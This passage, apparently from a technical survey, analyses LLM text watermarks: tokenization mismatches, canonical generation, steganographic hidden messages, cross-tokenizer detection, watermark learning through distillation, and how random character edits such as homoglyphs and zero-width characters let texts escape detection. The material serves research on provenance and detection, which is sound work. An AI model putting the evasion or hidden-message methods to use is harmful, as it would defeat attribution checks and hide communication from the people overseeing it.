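Some closed models don't reveal their tokens, but users can see how many they were billed for. For at least 7% of Turkish and Swahili prompts, an OpenAI model wrote identical texts with different token counts. The Gemini model in the study produced non-canonical token lists in under 1% of its outputs.

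Mismatches are not entirely independent. In longer translations into German by another OpenAI model, Chatzi and colleagues found that in 88% of cases where the model split a word non-canonically, it split every later occurrence the same way. A text that often repeats a name the model splits this way could therefore have far more mismatches than average.

### Why mismatches arise, and why many disappear

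The first cause is an unusual split of ordinary letters. In one of Yan and Murawaki's examples, Llama-2 wrote "eye" and "q", but its tokenizer splits the same text into "e", "y" and "eq". Chinese has no spaces between words, so a new split can also join the end of one word to the start of the next. Qwen2.5 wrote 医生 ("doctor") and 态度 ("attitude"), but the tokenizer returned 医, 生态 ("ecology") and 度.

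Characters that need several tokens can also cause a mismatch. Computers store most Chinese and Japanese characters as three bytes each, and a tokenizer that has no token for a rare character splits its bytes across several tokens. When the model has written only the first of these tokens, the bytes don't form a valid character, so the decoder typically prints a placeholder, which is tokenized differently from the model's output. The mismatch disappears once the model has written the remaining tokens.

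Llama-2 also produced start-of-text and end-of-text markers in the middle of its output. Yan and Murawaki's decoder removes these markers, so they are missing from the second list and no later token can restore them. A service that stops at the end marker would avoid many of these cases, so the Llama-2 rates may be higher than those of a deployed model.

Yan and Murawaki measured how often a mismatch caused by a newly written token had disappeared by the end of the text. The share was 82% for Swallow and 88% for Qwen2.5, but only 9% for Llama-2. In 100-token texts, 60% of Qwen2.5's mismatches disappeared after one more token and another 28% after two. The high share for Swallow explains why it has fewer affected texts than Llama-2, even though the candidate tokens that would cause a mismatch have six times as much probability in Swallow.

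These disappearances seem to contradict a theorem by Chatzi and colleagues that adding tokens to a non-canonical list can never make it canonical. Their proof covers BPE, WordPiece and Unigram (the tokenization algorithm, not the watermark). For BPE, the merges that built the earlier tokens of a canonical list never involved its last token, so the same merges would have built them without it. The list is therefore still canonical when its last token is removed.

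The two findings are compatible because the tokenizer would split a half-written character's bytes in the same way, so its tokens are essentially canonical. The lists differ only because the decoder inserts a placeholder. But a word like "eyeq" stays mismatched whatever follows. Chatzi and colleagues note exceptions involving white space and common English contractions. These occur because tokenizers cut text into chunks before applying BPE, and further text can move those cuts.

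### Rollback and its effect on detection

To find out whether a candidate token would cause a mismatch, Yan and Murawaki's program takes four steps:

1. It appends the candidate to the tokens written so far.
2. It decodes the whole list into text.
3. It tokenizes that text.
4. It flags the candidate if the new list differs from the original.

For watermarking, Yan and Murawaki let the model generate q more tokens before deciding whether to reject a flagged token, because rejecting every flagged token immediately would prevent the model from writing characters that need several tokens. If the lists agree again within those q tokens, generation continues. Otherwise, the program deletes the flagged token and the q tokens after it, then samples again without the flagged token. This rollback made generation 0.9% to 5.4% slower. Yan and Murawaki set q to 2 for Llama-2, whose mismatches rarely disappear,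 and to 10 for the other models.

They then generated 500 texts of 200 tokens with and without rollback for each of four watermarks. KGW, Unigram and SelfHash (a KGW variant with a wider context) used γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. These are the results for Llama-2:

| Watermark | Context width | Average score without rollback | With rollback | AUC without rollback | With rollback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
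| KGW | 1 | 7.58 | 7.73 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| SelfHash | 4 | 7.33 | 7.44 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Unigram | 0 | 7.76 | 7.77 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Gumbel | 5 | 21.43 | 23.60 | 0.952 | 0.956 |

Given the mismatch rates, even these small gains seem too large to come from tokenization alone. At a rate of 0.23%, a 200-token text has about half a mismatched token on average, which disturbs about one position at h = 1. A KGW score of 7.58 means each position contributes 0.27 green tokens above chance, so z should fall by about 0.03, a fifth of the measured difference. The green bonus can make unusual tokens more likely, so watermarked text may have more mismatches than the ordinary samples, but twice as many would still lower z by only 0.06. If the two groups of 500 texts are independent samples, chance could move the difference between their averages by about 0.1. The KGW gains on the other two models were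 smaller, from 8.05 to 8.07 for Swallow and from 8.47 to 8.54 for Qwen2.5.

Mismatches explain only a small part of the 10% gain for Gumbel sampling, although that gain looks more important. With a context of five tokens, an average of half a mismatched token disturbs about three of 200 positions, or 1.5% of the evidence. Gumbel scores also vary widely, with some texts near chance and others far above it, as the average of 21 and AUC of only 0.952 show. Their averages over 500 texts are therefore less stable than the KGW averages. On Qwen2.5, the Gumbel score rose by under 2%.

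Round-trip mismatch is therefore a minor problem for detectors that add up evidence over a whole passage. Even in the weak-watermark example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, where a quarter of texts scored between 4 and 5, lowering each score by 0.03 would reduce the true positive rate by less than one percentage point.

Mismatches may have a clearer effect on measures of text quality. Perplexity indicates how improbable a text is under a language model, and evaluators usually compute it on re-tokenized text. Qwen2.5 gave 态度 a probability of 5% after 医生, but gave 生态 a probability of about one in 700,000 after 医. A few tokens this improbable can noticeably raise a text's perplexity, and Yan and Murawaki suggest this is why rollback lowered the average perplexity for KGW from 20.55 to 19.56.

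### Codes and hidden messages

A single mismatch can do much more damage to the multi-bit scheme in *Look It Up*, where it can shift every later bit. The scheme encodes a 24-bit identifier as a 127-bit codeword, with one bit per token. The simplest decoder compares the bits it reads with every codeword, position by position, and picks the closest. If re-tokenization merges two tokens halfway through, the decoder compares each of the remaining 63 or so bits with the one next to the correct bit, and about half of them disagree. This causes about 32 errors, while the code can always correct only up to 17.

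Some mismatches don't change the number of tokens, so the later bits stay in place. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer turns "Th" and "ing" into "T" and "hing". But *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* also lists "Th" followed by "inging", which becomes three tokens. Since only some mismatches change the count, the 33.6% of 200-token Llama-2 texts with a mismatch is an upper limit on the share that would lose alignment. *Look It Up* cites this figure but doesn't measure how often these mismatches make extraction fail.

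The edit-distance decoder tolerates such shifts but is less accurate when the text is predictable. In 127-token texts from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, it recovered 61.6% of identifiers, compared with 90.2% for the position-by-position decoder. *Look It Up* therefore prevents the shift during generation. After each token, the program checks whether decoding and re-encoding changes the number of tokens, and draws a different token if it does. For a 200-token text, the checks take 139 milliseconds, about 1.2% of the generation time.

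Messages hidden in AI text (steganography) are at least as fragile as watermarks. The sender uses secret bits to choose among the model's likely next tokens, and the receiver runs the same model to recover the bits. One wrong token changes the model's later predictions, so the receiver can misread the rest of the message too.

Yan and Murawaki hid random 128-bit messages in generated text and failed to extract them from about 10% of Llama-2 texts, 7% of Qwen2.5 texts and 5% of Swallow texts. The failure rate reached 20% when Llama-2 was limited to four candidate tokens per step. Each token then carried 1.11 bits, so a message needed about 115 tokens. The 20% failure rate is close to the 17.7% of 100-token Llama-2 texts that contain a mismatch.

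The proposed remedy is stepwise verification. Before assigning bits to candidates, the sender and receiver both apply the four-step check and remove every flagged token. They always end up with the same candidates, so the receiver can recover the message as long as nobody alters the text. An older method removes any candidate whose text is the beginning of another candidate's, which excludes many harmless tokens. For Llama-2 texts carrying two to three bits per token, average perplexity was 17.7 with the older method and 8.7 with stepwise verification.

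### Generating only canonical tokens

Chatzi and colleagues propose canonical generation, in which the model can write only canonical lists of tokens. Their theorem makes this practical because it shows that adding tokens to a non-canonical list can never make it canonical. The program can therefore immediately reject any token that would make the list non-canonical, without ruling out any canonical text.

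Canonical generation draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and ranks the tokens by the total. Standard sampling would write the top token, but canonical generation checks the tokens in order and writes the first one that keeps the list canonical. This has the same effect as setting the probability of every non-canonical continuation to zero and scaling up the others in proportion. If canonical continuations hold 99% of the probability, the algorithm needs fewer than 1.01 checks per token on average. With BPE, each check covers only the candidate and the token before it.

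Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on German outputs that had become non-canonical under standard generation. They regenerated each output from the token where this happened, once with standard generation and once with the method. The method lowered the translation score from 0.72 to 0.70 for Llama and from 0.73 to 0.71 for Qwen. Accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed at 37% for Llama and fell from 63% to 62% for Qwen. Standard generation took 18 to 20 milliseconds per token, and the method added up to 3 milliseconds. The slight loss of quality probably arises because the restriction sometimes forces an unlikely continuation. For example, a model that has just written "no" cannot continue with "body".

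*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, which independently proposed the same restriction, treats this token-by-token filter as an approximation. The exact method is to generate complete texts and discard the non-canonical ones, which preserves the relative probabilities of the rest. At Qwen2.5's mismatch rate for 400-token texts, this would take about three attempts per text kept.

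Canonical generation should be easy to combine with a watermark. Gumbel sampling already ranks tokens using numbers derived from the key, so the model could write the highest-ranked canonical token. A green-list scheme could remove non-canonical tokens before sampling. Chatzi and colleagues measured quality and speed rather than detection, but the losses calculated above are small, so canonical generation could improve an ordinary detector only slightly. It would help multi-bit schemes more.

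### Changes made in publication

Even a canonical token list comes back unchanged after retokenization only if the published text is exactly what the model wrote. Yan and Murawaki's rates don't include changes made by word processors, websites or people copying a passage, because their program tokenized the decoded text directly. The estimates below come from the 200-token worked example in the previous section (75% green, z = 7.07), not from tests on published text.

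Word processors often replace straight quotation marks and apostrophes with curly ones. The curly versions are different characters with different tokens, so each replacement disturbs at least h + 1 positions. Six replacements would lower the expected score to 6.65 at h = 1 and to 6.01 at h = 4. The loss is larger if the new character also changes how the tokenizer splits the word around it.

Chat models often mark bold text with Markdown asterisks, which disappear when the formatted text is copied. This removes tokens that carried evidence of the watermark and changes the context of the tokens that follow. It can also change the token for the first word of the bold phrase, which has no leading space after an asterisk but usually includes one once the asterisks are gone. A heavily formatted answer would therefore lose more of its watermark signal than plain prose.

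Some web editors insert non-breaking spaces to keep words on the same line. Most English word tokens include an ordinary space, so when a non-breaking space replaces it, the tokenizer has to separate the word from the space. One such replacement damages the watermark signal about as much as a deliberate character edit. If an editor replaced every space, nearly every token position would lose its signal.

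When someone quotes an excerpt, the shorter length lowers the score more than a broken word does. Halving the passage lowers the expected score from 7.07 to 5.00. If the excerpt also starts in the middle of a word and the broken word remains a single token, the score falls to 4.75 at h = 4. The scheme in *Look It Up* is more sensitive to where an excerpt starts because its decoder treats the first token it receives as the first bit of the codeword, so an excerpt that starts 50 tokens into the text is misaligned by 50 positions.

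### Audio and image tokens

Mismatches are much more common when a model generates sound. A decoder turns the model's tokens into a waveform, and an encoder converts the waveform back into tokens, often different ones. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (Milis, Qin and colleagues, 2026) models this with r, the share of tokens that return unchanged. A KGW score is then proportional to r^(h + 1), the same rule as for randomly placed edits. For text, r is at least 0.994 in all of Yan and Murawaki's settings, so at least 97% of the score remains at h = 4. Milis and colleagues' predictions for one channel of the music model MusicGen imply an r of about 0.81, which would leave 36% at the same h.

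The measured scores only partly follow the formula. At γ = 0.5, the formula predicts scores of 5.94, 4.84 and 3.94 for h = 0, 1 and 2, but the measured scores were 5.37, 5.65 and 4.61.

To reduce the loss, Milis and colleagues group tokens that the encoder often confuses and apply the watermark to the groups. A token can then change into another member of its group without affecting the score. For unmodified conversational speech from the model Moshi at h = 0, grouping raised the average of −log₁₀(p) from 8.5 to 42.5. Retraining the encoder and decoder so that they return the same tokens more often gave an average of 17.4.

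Images have the same problem. As Milis and colleagues describe, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) also retrained the image tokenizer to reduce these errors.

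## Experiments that change the tokenizer or the model

When a detector uses the model's own tokenizer, well under 1% of the tokens in unedited text differ from those the model wrote. With the tokenizer of another model family, nearly every token number differs. In research on such mismatches, "transfer" refers to two separate questions, whether a detector can find a watermark with the wrong tokenizer and whether a second model acquires a watermark by training on the first model's text. Experiments so far suggest that a detector with the wrong tokenizer finds almost nothing, but that a model can learn a watermark from text even if its tokenizer differs from the first model's.

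### Detection with the wrong tokenizer

In October 2026, Wang and Li published the most direct test. They generated watermarked text with Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OpenLLaMA-3B, using 500 prompts each from C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and LFQA (long answers to questions). They scored up to 200 tokens of each text, once with the tokenizer of the model that wrote it and once with each of five others (those of the other two models and of OPT, GPT-Neo and TinyLlama). For each dataset, they set the thresholds to flag 1% of 1,000 human texts.

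The test covered KGW, SynthID-Text, EXP, ITS and SIR. EXP and ITS are the two schemes from Kuditipudi and colleagues that use a key sequence. SIR uses the meaning of the preceding text to decide which tokens to favour, but still applies that decision to token numbers. The table gives the percentage of watermarked texts detected. Each figure for the wrong tokenizer is an average over 15 combinations of generator and tokenizer.

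| Watermark | Right tokenizer | Wrong tokenizer, C4 | Wrong tokenizer, Wikipedia | Wrong tokenizer, LFQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KGW | 99.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| SynthID-Text | 100.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| EXP | 99.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| ITS | 98.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| SIR | 96.5 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 2.2 |

The detector's threshold is set to flag 1% of human texts, so it would flag about 1% of these texts even if the watermark were undetectable. Detection is therefore at roughly chance level for four of the five schemes. Longer passages wouldn't help much, because the detector would have no watermark evidence to accumulate.

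Wang and Li stand to benefit from this result because their own scheme, ByteMark, needs no tokenizer. It detected 99.3% to 99.6% of its texts. However, they ran each competing scheme with its developers' released code, and the collapse is expected from how these schemes are defined.

### Why shared words don't help

All six tokenizers have single tokens for many common words, but this may not be enough for the watermark signal to survive, because the same word can have different token IDs. Suppose Qwen writes "model watermark" with a KGW watermark that hashes one previous token, and a detector uses GPT-Neo's tokenizer. Qwen's tokens are 1614 ("model") and 88006 ("watermark"), while GPT-Neo's are 2746 ("model"), 1660 ("water") and 4102 ("mark").

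1. Before Qwen writes "watermark", the watermarking code hashes 1614 with the key and uses the result to divide Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens into green and red. Suppose that 88006 is green and Qwen picks it.
2. The detector hashes 2746 instead. It gets an unrelated random seed and uses it to divide GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens.
3. The detector checks 1660 against this list. The token is green with probability γ, whatever Qwen did.
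4. The detector hashes 1660 and checks 4102 against another list, which Qwen's watermarking code never used. The result is again green with probability γ.

The detector would need the number 1614 to rebuild the right green list, so it doesn't help that "model" is a single token in both vocabularies. Removing the hashed context doesn't help either, because even Unigram's fixed list is tied to one vocabulary. Results for EXP and ITS support this, since neither method hashes any context and detection still fell to chance for both.

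### Exceptions among the tokenizers

Some combinations had higher rates than the averages. The highest was 14.4%, when the SIR detector used GPT-Neo's tokenizer on Qwen's Wikipedia texts. With Qwen's tokenizer, the same detector flagged 12.0% of OpenLLaMA's Wikipedia texts. Each combination had 500 texts, of which the detector would flag about five by chance, with a standard deviation of about two, so chance does not explain the 72 texts flagged at the highest rate.

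The exception seems to have more to do with the Wikipedia texts than with any similarity between the two tokenizers. OPT's tokenizer splits "watermark" and "paraphrase" in the same places as GPT-Neo's, yet the SIR detector with OPT's tokenizer flagged only 0.6% of the same Qwen texts. With GPT-Neo's tokenizer, the rate for Qwen fell to 1.4% on C4 and 3.6% on LFQA.

KGW shows a similar pattern. Its detector flagged an average of 3.3% of texts with OPT's tokenizer, and 5.4% in the highest case, compared with an average of 1.1% with the other tokenizers. GPT-Neo's tokenizer splits text similarly to OPT's but averaged only 1.3%, so similar splits again don't explain the difference.

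A more likely explanation is that the key gives common phrases a fixed colour. If a model uses some phrases more often than people do, and those phrases happen to be green under the wrong tokenizer, its texts will score above human texts even though the detector has not found a watermark. The same effect should sometimes lower scores, and with OpenLLaMA's tokenizer, KGW's AUC on Qwen's Wikipedia texts was 0.26, meaning that these texts mostly scored below human ones. The effect should be weaker for SynthID-Text, which uses a longer context, because longer phrases repeat less often. Its AUC with the wrong tokenizer stayed between 0.45 and 0.52.

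Wang and Li's rates compare watermarked model text with human text, so they could reflect a trace of the watermark or an ordinary difference in style. Running the same detectors on unwatermarked text from the same models would distinguish the two.

A shared name is no guarantee of compatibility. When the KGW detector used TinyLlama's tokenizer on OpenLLaMA's text, it flagged between 0.4% and 1.2%.

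The experiment leaves out the model pairs for which detection is most likely to work. If two models have exactly the same tokenizer, a detector built for one will split the other's text correctly. Successive versions of a tokenizer are harder because the vocabulary can change. Wang and Li's survey of 35 tokenizers lists 151,646 tokens for a Qwen2 model and 151,665 for a Qwen2.5 model. If the shared tokens kept their numbers, a scheme that hashes each candidate token's number separately, as SynthID-Text does, should still work. A scheme that shuffles the whole vocabulary to draw its green list might not, because adding even one token can change the shuffle.

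### Trying several tokenizers

A KGW detector that tries six tokenizers at an FPR of 1% each flags 5.8% of human texts. For the other schemes, Wang and Li found rates from 5.4% for SIR to 5.8% for SynthID-Text. Six independent tests would flag 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.85%. A human text that scores high with one tokenizer is therefore hardly more likely than other human texts to score high with a different one.

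The standard way to correct for running several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-positive rate (FPR) by the number of tests. With six tests and a total FPR of 1%, each test is allowed about 0.17%. This keeps the total at or below 1% even if the tests are related. A detector could instead use the highest of a text's six scores and set one threshold based on the highest score of each human text. That would gain little here, because the tests behave almost as if they were independent.

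How much the correction reduces detection depends on the strength of the watermark. The following estimates assume that z-scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that watermarked text has an average z-score of 4 with the right tokenizer.

| Tokenizers tried | FPR allowed for each | Threshold | Watermarked texts detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 95% |
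| 6 | 0.17% | 2.94 | 86% |
| 35 | 0.029% | 3.44 | 71% |

For the stronger watermark in the earlier worked example, with an average z of 7.07, the detection rate would stay above 99.9% even with 35 tokenizers. The correction therefore lowers detection only slightly for long or strongly marked texts, but much more for short or predictable ones. Testing multiple keys also increases the number of tests to correct for. Six tokenizers with ten possible keys each require 60 tests.

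A search also has to include the right tokenizer. Without it, the correction still controls false positives, but the detector has almost no chance of finding the watermark, so a negative result is no evidence that the text is unwatermarked. This matters most for closed models whose tokenizers aren't public, since nobody outside the company can add them to the search.

### A document written by three models

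Wang and Li tested documents that no single tokenizer fits, because three models with different tokenizers wrote each one in turn. Pythia began from a C4 prompt, Qwen continued the text and OpenLLaMA finished it, each adding up to 100 tokens with the same key. Wang and Li repeated this for 500 prompts with KGW, ITS and ByteMark. For KGW and ITS, they scored the whole document with each of the three tokenizers and averaged the signal in a sliding window of five tokens.

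With each tokenizer, the KGW and ITS signals appeared only in the segment written by the matching model and stayed near zero in the other two. Sharing a key across the models didn't help, because both methods combined it with different token numbers in each segment. ByteMark's signal continued through all three segments, with no visible drop where the model changed.

These averages show where the signal is, but they don't measure how many documents a detector would catch. As a rough example, a 100-token segment with 75% green tokens at γ = 0.5 has an expected z-score of 5.0. If the detector scores the whole document, and the other segments add 200 tokens that are green at the chance rate, the expected score falls to 2.9. About 84% of such segments would pass a threshold of 4 on their own, but only about 13% of the whole documents would.

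A detector can recover some of this loss by searching for the watermarked part of a text. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) present a watermark from Meta based on Gumbel sampling. Its detector scores windows of different lengths and corrects for the number of windows tried. They placed 400 watermarked tokens inside unwatermarked Wikipedia text. A test on the whole document lost significance (p = 0.01) once the length reached about 4,000 tokens, while the window search still gave p-values below 10⁻⁴ at 12,000. The search did worse when they split the 400 tokens into five separate pieces.

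The Pythia and OpenLLaMA segments of a relayed document are equivalent to unmarked text for a detector that has only Qwen's tokenizer, so a window search should be able to find Qwen's segment. The detector would need the other two tokenizers to find the other segments.

### Learning a watermark across tokenizers

A watermark normally comes from code that runs alongside the model. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, asked whether a model can learn to generate watermarked text without that code. They trained a student model in two ways to imitate a watermarked teacher, a process called distillation.

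In logit-based distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. This requires a shared tokenizer, because the training compares the two lists of probabilities entry by entry. If the teacher has a single token for "watermark" and the student's tokenizer splits the word into "waterm" and "ark", the student has no matching entry to adjust.

In sampling-based distillation, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it in the usual way. Only text passes between the models, so their tokenizers can differ. Gu and colleagues used this method to train Pythia 1.4B on text from Llama 2 7B. The teacher generated 640,000 watermarked samples of 256 tokens each, or about 164 million tokens. The student then continued news passages with ordinary sampling. The detector split each continuation with Llama 2's tokenizer and scored the first 200 tokens.

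The table gives the median p-values and those for a second student, Llama 2 7B, trained with the same method. Text without a watermark would have a median p-value of 0.5.

| Watermark | Context width | Teacher | Llama 2 student | Pythia student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
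| Gumbel | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Gumbel | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Gumbel | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The Pythia student learned the watermark nearly as well as the Llama 2 student, although it had a different tokenizer and was a fifth of the size. With KGW at h = 1, more than half of the Pythia student's texts would pass a threshold of z = 4.

This doesn't conflict with the replacement experiment, because the detector used the tokenizer that the watermark was made for. Suppose that the key makes "rapid" green after "a" in Llama 2's vocabulary and leaves "quick" red. The process then has three stages:

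1. The teacher writes "a rapid" more often than it otherwise would. In the published samples, this is simply a preference for certain words in certain places.
2. The student splits the samples with its own tokenizer and learns the same preference, in terms of its own token numbers. It never sees Llama 2's numbers.
3. The student's text contains "a rapid" unusually often. Llama 2's tokenizer turns these words back into the numbers that the key marks as green.

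The right tokenizer for detection is therefore the one the watermark was built on, which may not be the one used by the model that wrote the text. An investigator who correctly identified Pythia as the source and used its tokenizer would presumably miss the watermark, although Gu and colleagues didn't test this.

Context width mattered far more than the change of tokenizer. With h = 0, the student has to learn one list of favoured tokens. With h = 1, the list depends on which of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens came before. With h = 2, it depends on the previous two tokens, which can form about a billion pairs, and 164 million tokens of training text can't cover most of them. More training helps. When Gu and colleagues used logit-based distillation to train a Llama 2 student five times as long on KGW with h = 2, the median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012.

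The learned watermark also reduced text quality. For KGW with h = 1, the Pythia student's text had a perplexity of 56.0, compared with 34.7 when the watermark was applied directly to Pythia and 26.4 for Pythia without a watermark. All of the student's training samples were watermarked with one key, so the experiment provides little evidence about models trained on data that is mostly not watermarked. Further training on ordinary text removed the learned watermark from Llama 2 students.

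### What a positive result says about the source

If a second model can learn a watermark, finding that watermark doesn't prove that the first model wrote the text. Gu and colleagues tested this with Llama 2-Chat 7B, which refused every harmful request in their benchmark. They trained Alpaca-7B on Llama's watermarked answers to other requests. The resulting model gave harmful responses 71% of the time, with a median watermark p-value of 0.002 and a median length of 593 tokens.

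Most of these responses would be flagged at a false positive rate of 1% and wrongly attributed to Llama 2-Chat. Most would not be flagged at a threshold of z = 4, since a p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a z-score of about 2.9. Alpaca is built on the first Llama model, which has the same tokenizer as Llama 2, so this test did not involve a change of tokenizer. The Pythia result suggests that a different tokenizer would not have prevented the misattribution.

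### Radioactivity

A company can also distill a competitor's model without consent, by training its own model on the competitor's output. Researchers call training data "radioactive" if it leaves a detectable trace in the model. Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 in work on images, and *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) applied it to watermarked text.

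They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, some of them with a KGW watermark (h = 2), and trained Llama-1-7B on mixtures of the two. Ordinary detection on the second model's output found too little, so they developed a test for cases where the tester can run the suspected model:

1. The tester feeds watermarked text from the first model into the suspected model.
2. At each position, the suspected model predicts the next token.
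3. The tester scores this prediction with the key, using the preceding tokens of the watermarked text as context.
4. The tester adds up the scores over hundreds of thousands of positions, leaving out repeated combinations and contexts that have already appeared in the input.

With 225,000 scored tokens, this test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training data was watermarked, even though the tester's watermarked text was different from the samples in the training set. A second version of the test needs only the suspected model's output. Without access to the training samples, it reached the same level with about 10% watermarked training data and about 10,000 queries to the model.

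Leaving out repetitions is essential because the prompts are watermarked themselves, and a model that copies phrases from them also copies green tokens. When repetitions were included, the text-only test gave average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on watermarked data. Leaving them out raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

Wider contexts again weakened the trace. When all the training text was watermarked and the text-only test scored 30,000 tokens, the average log₁₀(p) for KGW was −43.7 at h = 1, −10.2 at h = 2 and −1.4 at h = 4. Further training on human text weakened the trace but did not remove it. In a test with 10% watermarked data, the average log₁₀(p) went from −15 to −8. Gu and colleagues found that such training removes the watermark, but they scored short texts one by one, and a test that combines the scores of many more tokens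 can detect weaker traces.

*TextSeal*, published in May 2026, repeats this kind of test with current schemes. Sander and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to write solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a student model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the roughly 2,000 to 2,400 solutions per scheme that passed their quality checks. All schemes used a context of three tokens. The student's p-values were about 10⁻²⁵ for Gumbel sampling, 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal and 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text. TextSeal led partly because it had more usable solutions to train on. When every scheme had the same amount of training data, plain Gumbel sampling produced the strongest watermark signal in the student.

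Neither of these main experiments tests detection across different tokenizers. Llama 1 and Llama 2 share a tokenizer, and both models in the TextSeal test are based on Qwen. The test that scores the suspected model's predictions requires a shared tokenizer, because the key has to be applied to the number of the predicted token. For example, "model" is token 1566 in Pythia but 1614 in Qwen, so a key made for Qwen would give a meaningless score to a Pythia model's prediction of it. The text-only version doesn't require a shared tokenizer, because the tester can split the suspected model's text with the first model's tokenizer, as Gu and colleagues did with Pythia's text. That should make it possible to detect unauthorised training across model families, but probably only with a narrow context or a very large number of queries.

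These p-values are also much smaller than a detector could get from a single text. For SynthID-Text, 10⁻¹⁴ corresponds to a z-score of about 7.5 over more than a million scored tokens. If the evidence is spread evenly, a 200-token passage would have an expected z-score of less than 0.1. The test can show that a model was trained on watermarked text, but an instructor could not use it to detect the watermark in one essay from that model.

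## Experiments with random character edits

Even with the right tokenizer, a detector can miss a watermark if someone changes characters in the text. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described here, the editor has no access to the detector and doesn't know which watermark the text carries, so the edits fall at random positions. OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3-8B generated the texts by continuing news passages, and most of the texts are 100 tokens long.

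The test covered five watermarks: KGW (with h = 1), Unigram, SynthID-Text, Unbias and DIP. Unbias and DIP change the model's probabilities at each position, but the changes average out over all keys. One version of Unbias shuffles the vocabulary in an order set by the key and the preceding tokens, rejects the first half and doubles the probabilities of the rest (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Watermark under Fire*). DIP works similarly, but its detector doesn't need the language model.

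### Five classes of edit

| Class | Change | Effect on the split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typo | A neighbouring key replaces a letter, such as "r" for "t" | The vocabulary rarely has a token for the new spelling, so the tokenizer builds it from shorter pieces |
| Deletion | A letter disappears | The same, with one letter fewer |
| Swap | Two neighbouring letters change places, as in "thier" | The usual merges fail around both letters |
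| Insertion | A space or an invisible zero-width character appears inside a word | The word breaks in two at that point |
| Homoglyph | A look-alike character replaces a letter | The tokenizer can't merge the new character with the letters on either side, so the word usually breaks into three or more pieces |

A typo, deletion or swap can also turn one common word into another, such as "form" into "from". The edit then replaces one token with another and damages the watermark no more than a synonym would. A homoglyph almost never produces another word in the vocabulary. This may partly explain why homoglyphs removed the watermark more often than the other four classes, especially when only 5% or 10% of tokens were edited.

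Each edit changes one character in one token, and the edit rate is the share of tokens changed. Zhang and colleagues found that tokens in this kind of text average 5.18 characters, so an edit rate of 10% changes only about 2% of the characters.

### Detection after random edits

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also replaced tokens with synonyms at the same edit rates. The table gives results for character edits first and synonyms second, averaged over the two models. A text escapes if the detector no longer flags it.

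| Watermark | AUC at 10% | AUC at 30% | AUC at 50% | Texts escaping at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unigram | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.991 / 0.998 | 0.949 / 0.974 | 12% / 5% |
| KGW | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.951 / 0.984 | 0.775 / 0.883 | 22% / 8% |
| SynthID-Text | 0.989 / 0.994 | 0.776 / 0.845 | 0.580 / 0.634 | 16% / 9% |
| DIP | 0.964 / 0.975 | 0.697 / 0.726 | 0.569 / 0.574 | 74% / 66% |
| Unbias | 0.965 / 0.974 | 0.707 / 0.726 | 0.558 / 0.582 | 72% / 66% |
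| Average of all five | 0.983 / 0.989 | 0.824 / 0.856 | 0.686 / 0.729 | 39% / 31% |

Character edits weakened detection more than synonym replacement did. The difference in AUC was modest, but it was clearer in the escape rates of the three stronger schemes. At a 10% edit rate, 17% of KGW, SynthID-Text and Unigram texts escaped detection after character edits, compared with 7% after synonym replacement. Most DIP and Unbias texts escaped detection after either kind of edit.

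Differences in context width explain much of the ranking, because fewer positions survive random edits when the context is wider. At an edit rate of 10%, 90% of positions survive for Unigram, 81% for KGW and 59% for the version of SynthID-Text described earlier, which has a context of four tokens. At an edit rate of 30%, the figures are 70%, 49% and 17%, and at 50% they are 50%, 25% and 3%. Zhang and colleagues used the default settings of a software toolkit, MarkLLM, for SynthID-Text, DIP and Unbias, and don't state the context widths of these three methods.

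The worked model from the section on theory can be tested against these results. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that 79.75% of OPT-1.3B's tokens were green at the same γ and δ (0.5 and 2). With that share, 100 tokens, and the assumption that each character edit splits a token in three, the model gives these AUCs:

| Watermark and edit | Predicted at 10%, 30%, 50% | Measured at 10%, 30%, 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
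| KGW, characters | 0.999, 0.948, 0.771 | 0.999, 0.951, 0.775 |
| KGW, synonyms | 1.000, 0.980, 0.854 | 1.000, 0.984, 0.883 |
| Unigram, characters | 1.000, 0.990, 0.932 | 1.000, 0.991, 0.949 |
| Unigram, synonyms | 1.000, 0.998, 0.982 | 1.000, 0.998, 0.974 |

Some of this agreement is probably luck, since the measured values are averages that include a second model and the green share comes from a different experiment. Still, it suggests that the gap between character edits and synonyms arises mostly because the extra tokens dilute the watermark.

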